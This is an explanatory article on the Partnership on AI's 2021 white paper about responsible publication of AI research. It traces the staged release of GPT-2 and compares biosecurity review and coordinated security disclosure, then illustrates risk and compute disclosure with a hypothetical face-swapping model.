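# The Partnership on AI's 2021 Recommendations for Responsible Publication of AI Research

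## What are the recommendations, and why did GPT-2 prompt them?

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is a white paper about how to publish artificial intelligence research that other people could put to harmful use. The Partnership, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, released it on 6 May 2021 after two years of meetings. It contains six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, for the people who lead research teams, and for conferences and journals:

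1. Researchers should report more in their papers: what the work adds and what it is for, what it might do to society, and how much computing power it took.
2. Researchers should make talk about the possible effects of their work a normal part of research, from the first idea onwards.
3. Research leaders should have their teams review possible harms early, while a project can still change course.
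4. Research leaders should commend people who point out possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to judge how well authors have engaged with the effects of their work.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, staffed by experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

The Partnership calls these effects "downstream consequences", meaning the ways research affects society, usually once somebody applies it. Research ethics, by contrast, concerns how scientists treat participants, data and workers during a study. A team could collect every photograph for a face-recognition system with consent, store them all securely, and still hand a better surveillance tool to a government that abuses it. The white paper also defines "publication" broadly, counting blog posts and code as well as journal articles.

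The first five recommendations call for more disclosure, more discussion or closer reading. Even the sixth asks reviewers to look for a way to publish a risky paper in some form. The Partnership considers it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible. Yet the discussion that led to the white paper began when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a decision that drew attention because AI researchers normally shared their work openly.

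### How AI researchers published around 2019

A researcher with a new result in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, usually wrote a paper and sent it to a conference. Conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the field's largest, serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other sciences. Each submission goes through peer review, in which a few other researchers, normally unpaid, judge whether it is sound, new and important. Because this takes months, many authors first posted a preprint, a version that no reviewer had yet approved, on a public archive where anybody could read it immediately. Some work never went through peer review, and companies often announced results on their own blogs.

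Many authors published their code along with the paper, and some also published the trained model, which is a bigger step. A model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts little by little as it works through the training data. Having the weights spares another group from finding the data and paying for the computing, which it would still have to do with the code alone. The group can run the model on its own machines and train it further on material it chooses (researchers call this fine-tuning), and the original developer cannot take the copy back.

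AI researchers expected one another to share their work. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, described a norm of openness that the field's early leaders had deliberately created so that others could check each advance and build on it. Researchers also had career reasons to publish, since publications bring jobs, tenure and grants, and in a crowded field a team that waits may find that another has published first. The Partnership added a safety argument, that wide publication lets outsiders find and reduce harms the original team missed. Secrecy is also less fair because, as Crootof pointed out, it favours large institutions over small ones.

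Technology companies had already drawn criticism for departing from the norm of openness by publishing papers without the data or code behind them. The Partnership conceded in the white paper that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding something out of caution or to protect valuable property. Biologists and computer security specialists, who routinely handle dangerous information, had developed procedures for such cases, but AI researchers had very few.

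### An adviser without powers

The field also had no authority that could impose such procedures, and the Partnership was never meant to be one. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 to improve public understanding of AI and work out best practices (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Those five companies and Apple supplied early grants. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws give companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats, corporate members contribute money yearly, and directors do not decide what any single project concludes. The Partnership has since grown to more than 140 member organisations in 17 countries. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as members, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC,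 UNICEF and the Oxford Internet Institute.

The Partnership's recommendations are not binding. Quartz reported that at the Partnership's launch, its co-chairs, Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, told journalists that it was not a regulator and would not punish members that broke its principles. The white paper also carries a notice that it does not represent the views of any specific member. A company could therefore help fund the Partnership and send staff to help draft the recommendations without following them.

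Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020, seven months before the white paper came out. It had joined to influence how companies behave, but wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This is one group's judgment after about a year as a member. Access Now also left because it wanted outright bans on some technologies, which PAI was unlikely to endorse because its members included companies that made them.

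### The release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved the links. By predicting one word after another, GPT-2 could continue any opening it was given. From two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, it produced a coherent news story of nine paragraphs. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, though OpenAI had not trained it for any of those tasks and specialised systems did them better.

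OpenAI reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed subject without warning and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

OpenAI had built GPT-2 in four sizes, and in February it released only the smallest, together with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It said it worried that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People could already do all of these things, but OpenAI worried that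 software that writes passable text would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run.

OpenAI also wanted the field to discuss publication. It called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it, but said that holding it back would limit how many organisations could do so at first and would leave time for discussion. It promised to revisit the question publicly after six months.

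By May OpenAI was calling its plan "staged release". It would publish a family of models one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and look at what people did with each before releasing the next. It released the second size that month and offered the two largest to selected partners who were studying misuse and how to counter it. It had considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. In August OpenAI released the third size and published a standard legal agreement that others could reuse for sharing unreleased models between organisations. The largest model came out in November, nine months after the announcement.

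| Release, 2019 | Parameters (corrected) | Parameters as first stated | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Model-sharing agreement, first version of a report on the release |
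| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, updated report |

Accounts of the episode give different sizes for the GPT-2 models because OpenAI first miscounted, as it later explained in a note beside the published code. Crootof, writing in October 2019, still used the old numbers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the corrected ones.

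OpenAI based its decision to release the largest model partly on a survey by Cornell University researchers, who had asked people how credible they found the output of the different models. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, the second largest 6.72 and the third largest 6.07. By that measure, moving from the second largest model to the largest seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Other organisations had released larger language models by then, and OpenAI kept to its timetable partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

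In 2019, OpenAI could fairly call the quality of GPT-2's text unprecedented. That is easy to forget now because the model is very weak by present standards. Any current chatbot writes better and follows instructions, which GPT-2 was never trained to do, and nobody today would think of withholding it.

### Hype, or the start of a norm?

Reactions split roughly by profession. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, later found that many machine-learning researchers had seen the affair as a deliberate attempt to create hype and attract the press. Many also thought that OpenAI was damaging academic openness by making its results harder to replicate and verify. According to Crootof, others accused OpenAI of scaremongering or of betraying its mission, and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

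The critics had a solid point about replication. In February OpenAI published record scores on standard language tests without releasing the model that produced them. For most of 2019, an outside researcher who wanted to check those scores had to become a partner of OpenAI or build a copy of the model, as a few groups did. The charge of hype is harder to judge because it concerns motive. OpenAI had hand-picked the sample texts that so impressed readers, but it disclosed this in a footnote and said it thought they were fairly representative. A company interested only in publicity also had no need to mention that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, or to admit in the announcement that its decision to withhold the model might be wrong.

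People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as an attempt to begin a norm for research that others could misuse, "even if this particular work was not especially risky", as CSET put it. Crootof, a law professor, similarly argued that the field needed principles for the next case, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. Crootof had some connection to OpenAI. The company thanked the professor in its announcement for comments on a draft, and Crootof thanked two of its staff in the article. Crootof granted that a company can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that suits it commercially, and proposed partial openness as a remedy. A developer can describe what a system does and why it is holding the system back, and let others judge whether the reasons are credible.

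Crootof also pointed out that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one it has released. This is a reason for caution, but a field that followed it strictly would publish almost nothing, because nobody can predict all the ways people might misuse a piece of research. The field would then lose the benefits of publishing along with the harms.

Critics and supporters disagreed less than it seemed, because most critics were talking about GPT-2 while most supporters were thinking of the models that would follow it. Someone could believe that OpenAI had overrated its model and still believe that researchers needed an agreed way to handle a truly dangerous one, which they plainly lacked in 2019. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, said during the dispute that the field had no consensus on responsible disclosure and that this should concern everyone. Governments,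 companies and professional bodies were publishing many ethical principles for AI, but Crootof found only a few documents, including OpenAI's own charter, that even acknowledged that limited release might sometimes be right.

Without a shared rule, some developers followed OpenAI's. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released a text generator with 345 million parameters, reasoning that others had already released models of that size. This was a weak basis for a norm, because developers were relying on one company's guess about its own model.

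The Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI about publishing AI research in March 2019, and OpenAI then joined its project on publication norms for machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the project aimed to keep as much of the benefit of open publication as possible while reducing the risks of advanced systems. The project was considering tools such as staged release and internal review.

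## How did the Partnership on AI arrive at its recommendations?

At the dinner in March 2019, guests split into groups and played the role of a technology company's review panel. They had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical major advance by the company's researchers. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Each advance included a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The groups considered systems that generated video, found security flaws in software, held conversations or answered questions about a text.

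The panels started with ordinary risk assessment, asking how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources a wrongdoer would need, whether anyone could separate the good uses from the bad, and what society would lose by waiting. They then had to consider timing. Other laboratories were probably making similar progress, so a company that kept its result secret might delay the technology by only a few months or years. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested that a review panel might do better to ask how long to wait, and what anybody could do in the meantime, than to ask whether to publish at all. Several participants added that news of a large project can leak and force a company to decide before it is ready.

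Many participants also thought that a company could do more at the start of a project than at the end. Once researchers have spent the money and built the system, a panel can only suppress it or allow its release, whereas a team that spots a danger early can change the design or drop the idea. Two years later, this argument became the white paper's third recommendation, that research leaders should have possible harms reviewed early. The recommendations also address the question about a wrongdoer's resources. The Partnership on AI wants authors to report how much computing power they used, partly because the figure indicates what others would need to build something similar.

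After the dinner, the organisers reported the views of 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought that review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. The organisers called each group significant but gave no numbers. The researchers agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, it should use common rules rather than have each organisation invent its own.

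This was a weak agreement, because someone who opposed every restriction could accept it without giving anything up. But it gave the Partnership, which had members on all sides and no power over any of them, an obvious job. Its project page listed ways careful people could hinder each other if they had no common rules. A company that delays a system while it prepares safeguards may see a competitor launch a similar one with none. A conference that requires authors to publish data may reject a paper from a team that withholds its data for safety. Another team may publish only the parts of its work it considers harmless, and a student may then rebuild the rest from them.

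### What the researchers disagreed about

Later in 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to explain the split in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They began with the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI from 2018. One of its principles is that it is prudent to restrict access to AI research when misuse would probably endanger public health or safety. Nobody can fully follow that principle while also following another in the Declaration, that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

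Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how the world works, although they accepted that some people value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction on principle. The first difference is over what could go wrong. Some people worry that criminals or propagandists will misuse a published system, while others worry that secrecy will leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control of the technology. Both groups are predicting harm, so an appeal to caution does not settle whether to restrict publication.

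People also disagreed about whether withholding research works. If there is enough demand for a technology, another group will probably build and release it, and the first group's restraint will have achieved little. But even a short delay can matter if somebody uses it to build defences, as software companies do when they fix a security flaw before it becomes public. Whittlestone and Ovadya did not try to estimate how often each of these happens. They asked conferences and laboratories to experiment with different approaches and share the results.

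The remaining disagreement was about how soon dangerous systems would arrive. People who saw no danger in the systems of 2019 could still want procedures ready if they expected dangerous ones soon, but they had little reason to prepare if they thought such systems were a long way off. Models far more capable than GPT-2 arrived within a few years, which settled much of the disagreement.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that AI research was less open than its defenders tended to assume. Few researchers always published a complete system that others could run, and laboratories chose which results to promote and to whom. Researchers were therefore already choosing among many kinds of release, mostly for practical and commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya added that this did not justify closing research further.

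The Partnership responded to the worry about concentrated power by arguing that established institutions for deciding what to publish would make it harder for a laboratory to cite misuse as an excuse for keeping an advance to itself. This works only if people outside the laboratory have some say in the decision, because a company gains no legitimacy from a procedure in which it alone judges its own research.

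Whittlestone and Ovadya listed five questions for anyone designing such institutions: what forms a release can take, when each is appropriate, how people should decide, who should take part, and who should manage and fund the process. The white paper covers how to decide and who should take part in the most detail. It gives examples of limited release, including redaction and access for vetted individuals, but no rule for when to use them, because the Partnership postponed sorting research into risk levels. It covers funding the least. The Partnership admitted that journals and conferences do not usually pay reviewers directly, and that some of the outside experts it hoped to recruit might have no employer to pay for their time.

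### The consultations of 2020

The Partnership also surveyed the public through an online form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, which listed 13 ideas for addressing the problem. Respondents rated each on a scale from "actively harmful" to something they would find useful themselves. The ideas included a paper on best practices, a tool to help researchers assess risks, a website where people could review the risks of one another's papers, a steering committee of experts, and a campaign for governments to regulate the publication of AI research. The Partnership stressed that it did not necessarily endorse any of them. The white paper gives no tally of the answers, so it doesn't show how much they influenced the recommendations. The Partnership ultimately wrote the paper on best practices, and none of its six recommendations was for regulation.

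The public meetings are better documented. The Partnership held two with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, on 13 and 20 May 2020. That September, the institute's staff published *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, which contains six proposals and presents their own analysis, supplemented by participants' contributions. The Partnership did not say which recommendations came from which meetings, so the table compares the institute's proposals with the Partnership's recommendations but does not show whether one influenced the other.

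| Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020 | Nearest match in the white paper, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and a record of papers rejected as too risky | A separate expert review for risky papers, but no record of rejections |
| Longer page limits, so that authors can report negative results | Possibly longer papers, to make room for discussing consequences |
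| A network of peers to judge the risks and benefits of new models | A database of experts, as a task for later |
| Statements of broader impact at every conference and journal | One of several ways to have authors discuss consequences |
| Publication of expected results and impacts before a project starts | Early discussion within the research team |
| Peer review that asks about risk and demands more of riskier papers | Peer review of how well authors discuss consequences, with a separate review of the risk itself |

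The institute wanted its network of peers to borrow an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it. Reviewers would imagine encountering the new system as several different people, some much less privileged than themselves. The institute added that this was no substitute for recruiting reviewers from more varied backgrounds.

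The Partnership worked out its peer review proposal in the most detail. A journal would list specific risks and weight each by its severity. Every reviewer would score each risk's likelihood from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the risk's weight and add up the results. The journal would then average the reviewers' totals. For example, if two risks had weights of 2 and 10, a reviewer who scored them 4 and 1 would reach a total of 18 (2 × 4 + 10 × 1). If a second reviewer scored them 3 and 2, for a total of 26, the paper's average would be 22. If the average was above a fixed threshold, the journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

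The arithmetic is easy, but setting the weights is hard, and the field had no agreed way to compare, for example, biased hiring software with a disinformation tool. The institute conceded that the method could pass a dangerous paper as harmless, but defended it as a way to avoid a slow review of every paper, which it thought unrealistic given how many papers the field produced.

The Partnership considered seven objections to stricter norms. One was that they might create a "black market" in which rejected research circulates without criticism. The Partnership thought this unlikely, because researchers need respected publications for their careers and gain little by avoiding journals. That was too optimistic about AI, where researchers could already share their work in a preprint or a blog post. Everyone interested in a dangerous paper could easily have read it before a conference rejected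 it.

The institute was more worried that people would abuse the rules. Someone with a stake in a product could cite responsible release to suppress research showing that the product was risky, and a journal could exaggerate the dangers of work by researchers from marginalised groups. The institute proposed that journals keep a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, and let authors appeal. But in the same document it recommended depriving harmful research of attention. A public list of papers rejected as too dangerous would draw attention to them, and the institute did not resolve this conflict.

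### From the workshop to the white paper

By then NeurIPS had started its own experiment. For its 2020 conference, it required authors to include a broader impact statement on the good and bad effects their work might have on society, and it asked reviewers to flag ethical problems. On 12 December the Partnership co-hosted a day-long online workshop at the conference on what researchers owe the public. Rosie Campbell of the Partnership organised it with Carolyn Ashurst of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Campbell (2021) explained in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that the organisers gave most of the day to panel discussions because researchers had been arguing about impact statements on social media, where people seldom disagree productively.

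The programme published by NeurIPS (2020) lists six panels, on ethics in peer review, harms from AI research, controversial applications, the publication of language research, ways to anticipate risks, and the roles of funders, journals and others. The organisers also accepted 15 papers. Some people in the field regarded the new requirements as a crucial first step, while others doubted that AI researchers could judge the social effects of their work, since that might require different expertise and involving other people.

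The white paper contains a compromise on this point. The Partnership argued that researchers should describe what their work might lead to, because they know it best. Peer reviewers would have the narrower task of checking whether the researchers had thought about this properly, much as they check whether authors know the earlier literature. Only a separate panel from several disciplines would judge whether the danger was too great.

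In 2021 the Partnership's staff also held informal online sessions at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, for researchers who had to meet the new requirements. The hosts, Srikumar and Campbell (2021), wrote in *Publication Norms in Responsible AI (#2)* of "an emerging consensus" that AI researchers must consider the effects of their work on society. The white paper is less hopeful. The Partnership had found in its meetings that some researchers did not consider such effects their concern, others felt responsible but did not know what to do, and people who shared its goals often disagreed strongly about how to reach them. It decided to make recommendations anyway, because the research was moving too fast to wait for agreement.

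Campbell led the project and the writing. The Partnership thanked nine people for significant contributions, including Ovadya, Liesbeth Venema of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and Ben Zevenbergen of Google. It thanked another 20 for comments, including Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind and Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook. Ten of these 29 people worked at least partly for technology companies. The Partnership noted that they did not necessarily speak for their employers, so Brundage's comments did not commit OpenAI to the text, and neither did OpenAI's membership in the Partnership.

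Twelve of the 29 had also spoken at the NeurIPS workshop or chaired part of it, so the Partnership drew heavily on people who already cared about the question. It did not exclude sceptics. Zachary Lipton, who had suggested that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 either in vain or for publicity, served on the workshop's programme committee. But the researchers the Partnership most needed to persuade, those who thought that downstream consequences were outside their job, had less reason to take part.

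### What biology had to offer

Other fields had argued about dangerous research for much longer, and the Partnership studied two of their best-known disputes. It published a case study on bird flu in December 2020 and one on processor flaws, *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown*, in February 2021.

The bird-flu dispute concerned H5N1, a virus that seldom infects people but kills many of those it infects. Two research teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended removing parts of the research before publication. The board reversed its advice after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript.

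The US government had created the NSABB in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The Partnership encouraged AI researchers to consider, preferably before a disaster in their own field, whether they needed a similar body. AI researchers still don't have one. The Partnership saw two weaknesses in the model. The NSABB belongs to one country, whereas AI research is international. And because the board changed its mind, nobody learned whether the scientists and journals would have obeyed it.

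An advisory board for AI would also have a wider and vaguer job than the NSABB, which deals with biological research that somebody could turn into a threat to public health or national security. The Partnership's idea of downstream consequences also covers surveillance, biased software and the impersonation of real people, and reasonable people disagree about how bad some of these are. The same difficulty affects another idea the Partnership borrowed, the biosafety levels that set the precautions a laboratory must take with an organism. Biologists can rank organisms by how easily they spread and how many people they kill. For AI, the Partnership suggested considering factors such as whether a technique makes an activity vastly easier to scale up or has applications that could infringe human rights.

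Biologists had not settled the question of publication either. In 2018 a journal described how to make horsepox from scratch, although microbiologists had warned that the information could help somebody recreate smallpox. The NSABB has not been a dependable guide. According to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, it did not meet for more than two years after a 2012 discussion of the H5N1 research, and the government dismissed eleven of its original members during that gap. US law requires the board to exist, and NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists a maximum of 25 voting members. Yet according to a February 2026 opinion article in Infection Control Today, five seats were filled and the board had last met in November 2024. A voluntary AI board, with no law requiring it, could lapse even more easily.

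The US rules for such research have changed since the Partnership studied them. In 2024 the government combined its policies on dual-use biology (legitimate research that people could also use to cause harm) and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

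The U.S. government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it more transmissible or changing which species it infects. A scientist who proposed the ferret experiments today would therefore probably get no federal money, and journals would not have to decide what to cut from the paper.

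A new body of officials and experts, rather than the NSABB, must review any project that might produce such results before an agency can fund it. The government asked this body to finish each review within 90 days where practicable. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. For publication, the government only suggested that journals "should consider" special procedures for research of this kind and that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual.

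US biology has thus moved towards stopping dangerous projects before they begin, as the guests at the 2019 dinner favoured. But the government can do this because it pays for so much of the research. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly spend their own money. The policy also does not cover most purely computational biology, including the use of software to design new biological agents, though the White House is to convene a group to follow developments that involve both biology and AI.

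It is too early to say how well the policy works. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the projects the agency had already flagged on hold until it had written its own detailed requirements. Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who wanted tighter regulation feared the vague wording would leave them less certain about which studies the government would support. After more than a decade of official policies, biologists still have trouble defining the research they most want to control, which is not encouraging for a field that has barely started.

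### What computer security had to offer

Computer security specialists have a simpler custom, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program privately tells whoever maintains it and gives them time to fix it before telling the public. Users can install the fix before most attackers know about the flaw.

This works best when the flaw is small and one company can fix it. Leibowicz and colleagues had warned after the 2019 dinner that few security bugs are as widespread and deeply rooted as the problem of synthetic video. The Partnership's case study covered two that were, Meltdown and Spectre. These flaws in the design of computer processors could let a program read data, such as passwords, that the processor should have kept from it. *Lessons from the Meltdown and Spectre debacle* (Heiser and Yarom, 2018) explained that they affected billions of devices, from phones to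 cloud servers. They were also hard to repair because, according to the US National Academies, hardware fixes are far more difficult to deploy than software fixes.

Google's Project Zero, one of the teams that discovered the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, found them in June 2017, and the public learned of them in early January 2018. In between, companies that normally compete worked together in private, as some of their staff later recounted at a conference covered in SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown, Spectre backstory* (2018). So people can keep a serious secret for half a year and use the time well, even when the problem affects an entire industry.

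But they had to choose whom to tell. TechTarget quoted Christopher Robinson of the software company Red Hat, who thought that anybody who could add value should be included, though not everybody needed the full details. Many smaller cloud companies received no warning, and Digital Journal reported that they were unable to protect their customers because of what larger firms had done. Whittlestone and Ovadya had feared that restricted publication in AI could similarly give the best-connected organisations an advantage over everyone else.

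Some AI research fits this model fairly well. A company that built a system for finding software flaws, like the one in the dinner exercise, could let the makers of important software use it first and wait while they repaired what it found. Fake video doesn't fit because, in the Partnership's analysis, a realistic fake exploits a weakness in human vision, which no manufacturer can repair, so there is nobody in particular to warn. A laboratory could alert researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking credentials would take time and might lead to accusations of gatekeeping. It would also be hard to ask around for the right people without revealing that the technology existed, which might itself be dangerous.

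Coordinated disclosure also has a natural end, because the secrecy can stop once the repair is ready. A laboratory waiting for the public to become harder to fool has no such endpoint. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, whose text was dangerous mainly because people might believe it. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a repair was its program for detecting GPT-2's text.

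## What should a paper disclose about its risks?

The Partnership on AI wanted researchers to write down what their work might lead to, even though most AI papers describe nothing as urgent as a processor flaw and leave researchers with nobody in particular to warn. Three of its six recommendations address this through fuller disclosure in papers, discussion during projects and peer review.

### Kinds of research responsibility

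People often mean different things by "responsible research", so the Partnership separated downstream consequences and research ethics from research integrity and research culture. Research integrity means being honest and careful about findings, such as not inventing data and giving others enough detail to repeat the work. Research culture is the working environment, including how senior researchers treat junior ones and how much pressure everyone feels to publish quickly.

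All four affect one another. Pressure to publish quickly, which is a matter of culture, produces worse papers and leaves less time to think about misuse. But they need different remedies. An ethics board, for example, normally checks how a study treats its participants, not what other people might do with the results.

When NeurIPS first required broader impact statements in 2020, authors were confused about what to cover. Some thought they should discuss benefits, because the US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" mainly for the benefits of research. Others thought they should discuss only harms, and some included research ethics.

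Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) developed the distinction further in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*. They kept research integrity and downstream consequences, dropped research culture, and widened research ethics into "research process harms", which include harms to people who never took part in the study, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car being tested on a public road. They divided these three categories into ten components and listed measures that might help with each.

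The division is useful in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, Ashurst and colleagues noted that methods that protect the privacy of research subjects can make possible a study whose results somebody later uses to invade other people's privacy. They also found that scientists had well-developed ways of protecting research integrity, at least in theory, but agreed on very little about downstream consequences.

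*Rigor in AI* (2025) argues that researchers should stop treating scientific rigour and social responsibility as separate subjects. A benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) that does not measure what its makers claim is bad science, and it can hurt people once somebody relies on the result. In 2020 a large group of researchers protested against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics of such research have attacked both its science and its morality. The obvious danger is that somebody will believe the paper's claim, and a careful paragraph on misuse would not have removed that danger.

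### The three disclosures

The Partnership asked authors to state what their paper adds and what it is for. It complained that readers often cannot tell whether a paper slightly improves a benchmark score or introduces a new technique, and that many authors never mention an intended use. When a technique has an obvious harmful use, readers need to know its legitimate uses so they can weigh one against the other. The Partnership did not, however, demand that all research have a socially useful application. It also asked authors to point to countermeasures where they exist.

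The Partnership recommended that researchers discuss downstream consequences in every paper, even if a conference doesn't require it or the work never goes through peer review. It knew that many researchers felt unqualified to do this, and it did not expect a complete list of harms. It wanted them to practise so that the field would gradually improve.

The last item is the amount of computing power the research used, which is relevant to three kinds of responsibility. The first is research integrity, since other scientists need this figure to judge whether they can repeat the work. The figure also indicates the research's environmental impact, which Ashurst and colleagues count as a harm of the research process. Finally, it helps people anticipate downstream consequences by estimating who could build a similar system and misuse it.

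The Partnership also considered recommending that papers disclose their funding sources and any changes an employer had made to the paper. It left this for later because it did not know how anybody would enforce the disclosure of employers' changes.

The Partnership proposed that a paper's original discussion of risk be proportional to its contribution. Authors should concentrate on what their work newly makes possible and cite earlier papers for the risks that all such work shares. Everyone who makes face recognition more accurate, for example, has the same reason to worry about surveillance, and if every paper discussed this at length, readers would soon learn to skip the passage. A small advance may need only a short statement with a citation, while a breakthrough needs a substantial discussion.

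NeurIPS (2022) gave slightly different advice. It told authors to point out any direct path they saw to a harmful use, "even if it's not specific to your work", using the example of a better image generator that people could use for deepfakes. The two approaches are close in practice, since the Partnership also wanted authors to acknowledge shared risks by citing work on them, but readers are more likely to notice a sentence about a risk than to look up a citation.

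The size of the contribution matters, but the Partnership also mentioned how close the research is to being useful and how much is at stake when people use it. A new version of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, could end up in almost any AI system, so nobody could list its consequences. Software that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has far fewer uses, and many of them could seriously affect somebody's life. A year after the white paper, Ashurst and colleagues agreed that novelty and closeness to use might matter, but they still considered how to make disclosure requirements proportionate an open question. They also warned against burdening researchers to make up for a lack of laws on the systems companies deploy.

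### A face-swapping model

To illustrate these disclosures, suppose a university group has built a model that puts one person's face onto another person's body in a video. Earlier systems needed ten minutes of footage of the inserted face, but the new model needs only one photograph to make videos that look about as good.

Under contribution and motivation, the group would explain that its model needs less source material than earlier ones but doesn't produce a better picture. It might say that it built the model for film studios that want to put an actor's face on a stunt double. It would also name some programs for detecting altered video and, ideally, report whether they work on the new model's output.

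When discussing consequences, the group could cite earlier papers about faked speeches by politicians and faked sexual videos of film stars, because people could already make both. The model would also let them target someone who appears in no public video, because a profile picture would be enough. The group should therefore write mainly about private individuals, who could face blackmail, harassment at school or a fake message from a relative asking for money.

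In its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to say whether people could use their work for fraud, harassment, or impersonating public figures. A group that addressed only the impersonation of public figures would miss what was new about its own model.

Image generators put private people at risk. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image generators that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the roughly 2,000 versions the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women.

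### Who could afford to copy it?

Suppose the group trained its model on 8 processors for 7 days. That is 8 × 7 × 24 = 1,344 processor-hours, or about $2,700 if a processor costs $2 an hour to rent. Another group might need 1,000 processors for 30 days to get videos of the same quality, which is 720,000 processor-hours, or about $1.44 million. Many individual criminals could afford to train the first model, but probably only a company, a government or a very well-funded laboratory would pay to train the second. Readers need the computing figures to see how much the two papers differ in risk.

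The dollar amounts go out of date quickly. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median listed price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for processors from 2020 to 2023. At that price, the small model would cost about $2,150. For the newest processors, the median had risen from $2.12 to $5.45 in about two years, although a newer processor should also finish the work sooner. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in the rental price of one popular processor, the H100. Authors should therefore give the number of hours and the type of processor, so that readers can look up the current price.

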